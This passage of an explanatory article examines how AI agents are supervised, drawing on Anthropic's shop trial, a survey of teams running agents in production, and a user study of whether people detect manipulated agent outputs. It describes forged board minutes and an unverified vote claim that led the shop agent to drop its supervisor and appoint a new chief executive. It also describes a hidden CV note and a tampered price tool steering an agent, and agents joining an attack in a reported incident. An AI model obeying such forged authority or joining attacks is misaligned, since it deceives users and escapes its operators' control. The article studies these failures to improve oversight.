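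Anthropic found that fixed procedures helped more. Claudius had to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but they were more realistic. The inventory system also began to show what each item had cost. A third agent, which designed and ordered merchandise, was more useful than the supervisor, probably because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's. People still approved every purchase, since Claudius had no way to pay.

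The trial cannot isolate the effect of any one change, because Anthropic changed the models, tools, instructions and supervision in overlapping steps, and the employees gradually tired of bargaining. Still, the figures suggest that the supervisor partly replaced one kind of generosity with another.

### Forged board papers

Anthropic then handed control of the shop to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who tested both versions. According to the newspaper, one reporter showed Claudius a PDF as proof that the business was a public-benefit corporation whose mission included "fun, joy and excitement" for the staff. She also produced minutes of a board meeting that never took place, in which people from the chat were named as board members. The minutes recorded that the board had suspended Cash's approval powers and temporarily halted all sales for profit, and Claudius passed this news on.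 Anthropic confirms that the reporters found creative ways to get free goods.

The forged minutes described a board vote that never happened, in order to change the agents' goal and remove the supervisor's authority. A supervisor offers little protection if customers can send messages about who is in charge through the same channel they use for orders.

Anthropic staff had already shown this without any documents. During a vote on a name for the supervising agent, an employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for one option. Claudius accepted the claim and eventually announced that a colleague, Mihir, was the new chief executive. The people running the trial had to restore Cash to the post. A more reliable design would keep the list of who may give orders in a setting that only the operator can change, so that no message could alter it.

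### How organisations supervise their agents

Companies that use agents for real work mostly give them much less autonomy. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 people who build agents, both conducted between April and November 2025. The results below come from the 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilot use. Not everyone answered every question.

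Of the 60 respondents who said how many steps their agents take alone, 68% allow at most ten before a person steps in, and 47% allow fewer than five. Frequent stops give a person the chance to catch an error before much other work depends on it. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, the agents also follow a workflow set in advance rather than planning freely.

Only 31 people answered the question about how they check outputs, and they could choose several methods.

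| Method of checking | Share of systems |
|---|---|
| People, such as experts or users | 74% |
| A language model as judge | 52% |
| Fixed rules | 42% |

About 39% combine human checking with a language model. In the interviews, every team that used a language model as a judge also had people check answers. Typically, the judge gives each answer a confidence score, and experts review the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the rest. The sample is important because it can reveal errors in answers that received high confidence scores.

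Many teams also limit the damage an undetected error can do. One agent that investigates software outages can only write reports, and engineers decide what to change. Other agents work in a test environment until their output passes a set of rules. About half of the surveyed systems serve the organisation's own employees, who can usually spot and report an error more easily than customers.

Human checking is common partly because good automatic checks are rare. A program can test whether code runs, but a mistake by an agent that prepares insurance approvals may come to light only weeks later, when the insurer refuses to pay. Three quarters of the interviewed teams had no benchmark of their own and relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), a later study of how teams evaluate products built on language models, also found that teams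 want automated evaluation but still depend on the judgment of developers, users and experts.

These percentages come from a small and probably unusual group. The researchers found respondents largely through their own networks and events, and the interviewed teams worked mostly in the Americas. The survey covers agents in general, including those that work alone. It records how people supervise agents but doesn't measure how many errors those people catch. Companies may also let agents take more steps now that models have improved.

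### Whether people notice that an agent is misleading them

Stopping an agent after ten steps helps only if the person reviewing its work can see what is wrong. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can do this, with 303 participants, most of whom used language models frequently. Each person completed three of nine realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, writing a medical report or choosing transport, with an agent's help. The researchers had manipulated the agent in every task. In the hiring task, for example, a hidden note in a CV changed the candidates' ranking.

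Participants saw one of three warnings: a notice at the start, a small reminder beside every answer, or an alert that interrupted them when the agent's output was suspicious. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

| Warning | Participants | Noticed something wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Notice at the start | 183 | 8.6% |
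| Reminder beside every answer | 60 | 20.0% |
| Alert that interrupts | 60 | 25.0% |

Participants correctly described the manipulation far less often, in 2.7% of cases with the notice and 17.2% with the interrupting alert.

Li, Dai and colleagues present the 8.6% as a share of participants, but the numbers fit a share of tasks. The 183 people completed 549 tasks, and 47 of those would be 8.6%. Counted by person, 85 of the 303 (28%) noticed something in at least one of their three tasks. That is less alarming, but most people still noticed nothing in any of their three manipulated tasks.

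The comparison between warnings is less certain because the paper reports two different sets of group sizes without explaining why. Random assignment produced groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, but the results use groups of 183, 60 and 60. If the researchers regrouped people afterwards, the groups may have differed in more than the warning they saw. Every task contained a manipulation, so the study also cannot show how often the alerts would make people suspect an honest agent.

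The alert helped most where checking was easy. When the agent searched the web, the share of people who noticed rose from 9.8% with the notice to 50% with the alert. In the transport task, where an altered tool inflated a competitor's price so that the agent would recommend a favoured seller, the share rose only from 7.9% to 15%. The alert group had about 20 people per task, so 15% is about three people. Even with the alert, people had to look up the fares elsewhere to notice the false price.

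Suppose 20 in 1,000 trip plans contained this kind of manipulation, and a traveller had to approve each plan before payment. At these rates, travellers would detect about three of the 20 if shown an alert and about two if shown a notice. A planner that showed the seller's own price next to the agent's would make the check much easier.

Technical expertise gave participants no visible protection. With the notice, people with technical expertise spotted something in 6.8% of tasks, compared with 9.6% for everyone else. Li, Dai and colleagues call this an expert's paradox, but a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. Knowing that a task was risky did not help much either. Participants rated the medical task as the most serious of the nine, but noticed the manipulation in only 7.3% of cases.

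People who saw a reminder or an alert but missed the manipulation often reported trusting the agent more afterwards, because they took the warning as a sign that the system was well protected.

The evidence on training does not fully support Li, Dai and colleagues' conclusion that practice with simulated attacks is an effective way to teach people. Over 90% of the participants who had seen the reminder or the alert and noticed a manipulation said they would be more careful in future, but nobody was given a second set of tasks to show whether their detection had improved. The people who noticed had also started out with less trust in AI. A proper test would train some participants at random and then compare how many manipulations and false alarms each group reported weeks later.

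### Why live cases give no failure rate

An incident shows that something can happen, but not how often it does. Calculating a rate also requires the number of comparable runs in which nothing went wrong, which people who report incidents rarely publish. In the Hugging Face incident, about 58% of the agents on the board joined the attack. Because this figure comes from a single event, it can't be used to estimate how likely agents in another company's system are to do the same.

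*Agents of Chaos* describes eleven cases of failure and five of resistance, but these counts cannot be used as a failure rate. Shapira and colleagues set out to find weaknesses, chose which cases to present and did not record every unsuccessful attack. They state that they did not aim to estimate rates. A two-week trial with six agents was also too small to measure how often rare but serious failures occur.

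Company reports have a different bias. Anthropic sells the model that ran its shop, and the company chose which episodes to publish, although it did report many embarrassing ones. The production survey's main results cover systems that reached pilot use or production, so they omit projects that companies abandoned because their agents were unreliable.

Outside investigators depend on companies too. Greenblatt (2026), one of the Hugging Face investigators, notes in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI defined which dates counted as part of the incident. The records may also be unreliable. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, which is a problem for any method that finds faults by reading traces.

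METR has since called for independent investigations into why agents misbehave. According to The Decoder, these would establish which models and safeguards were involved, whether copies of a model colluded, whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fix would work. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests using a narrower one to publish basic facts sooner.
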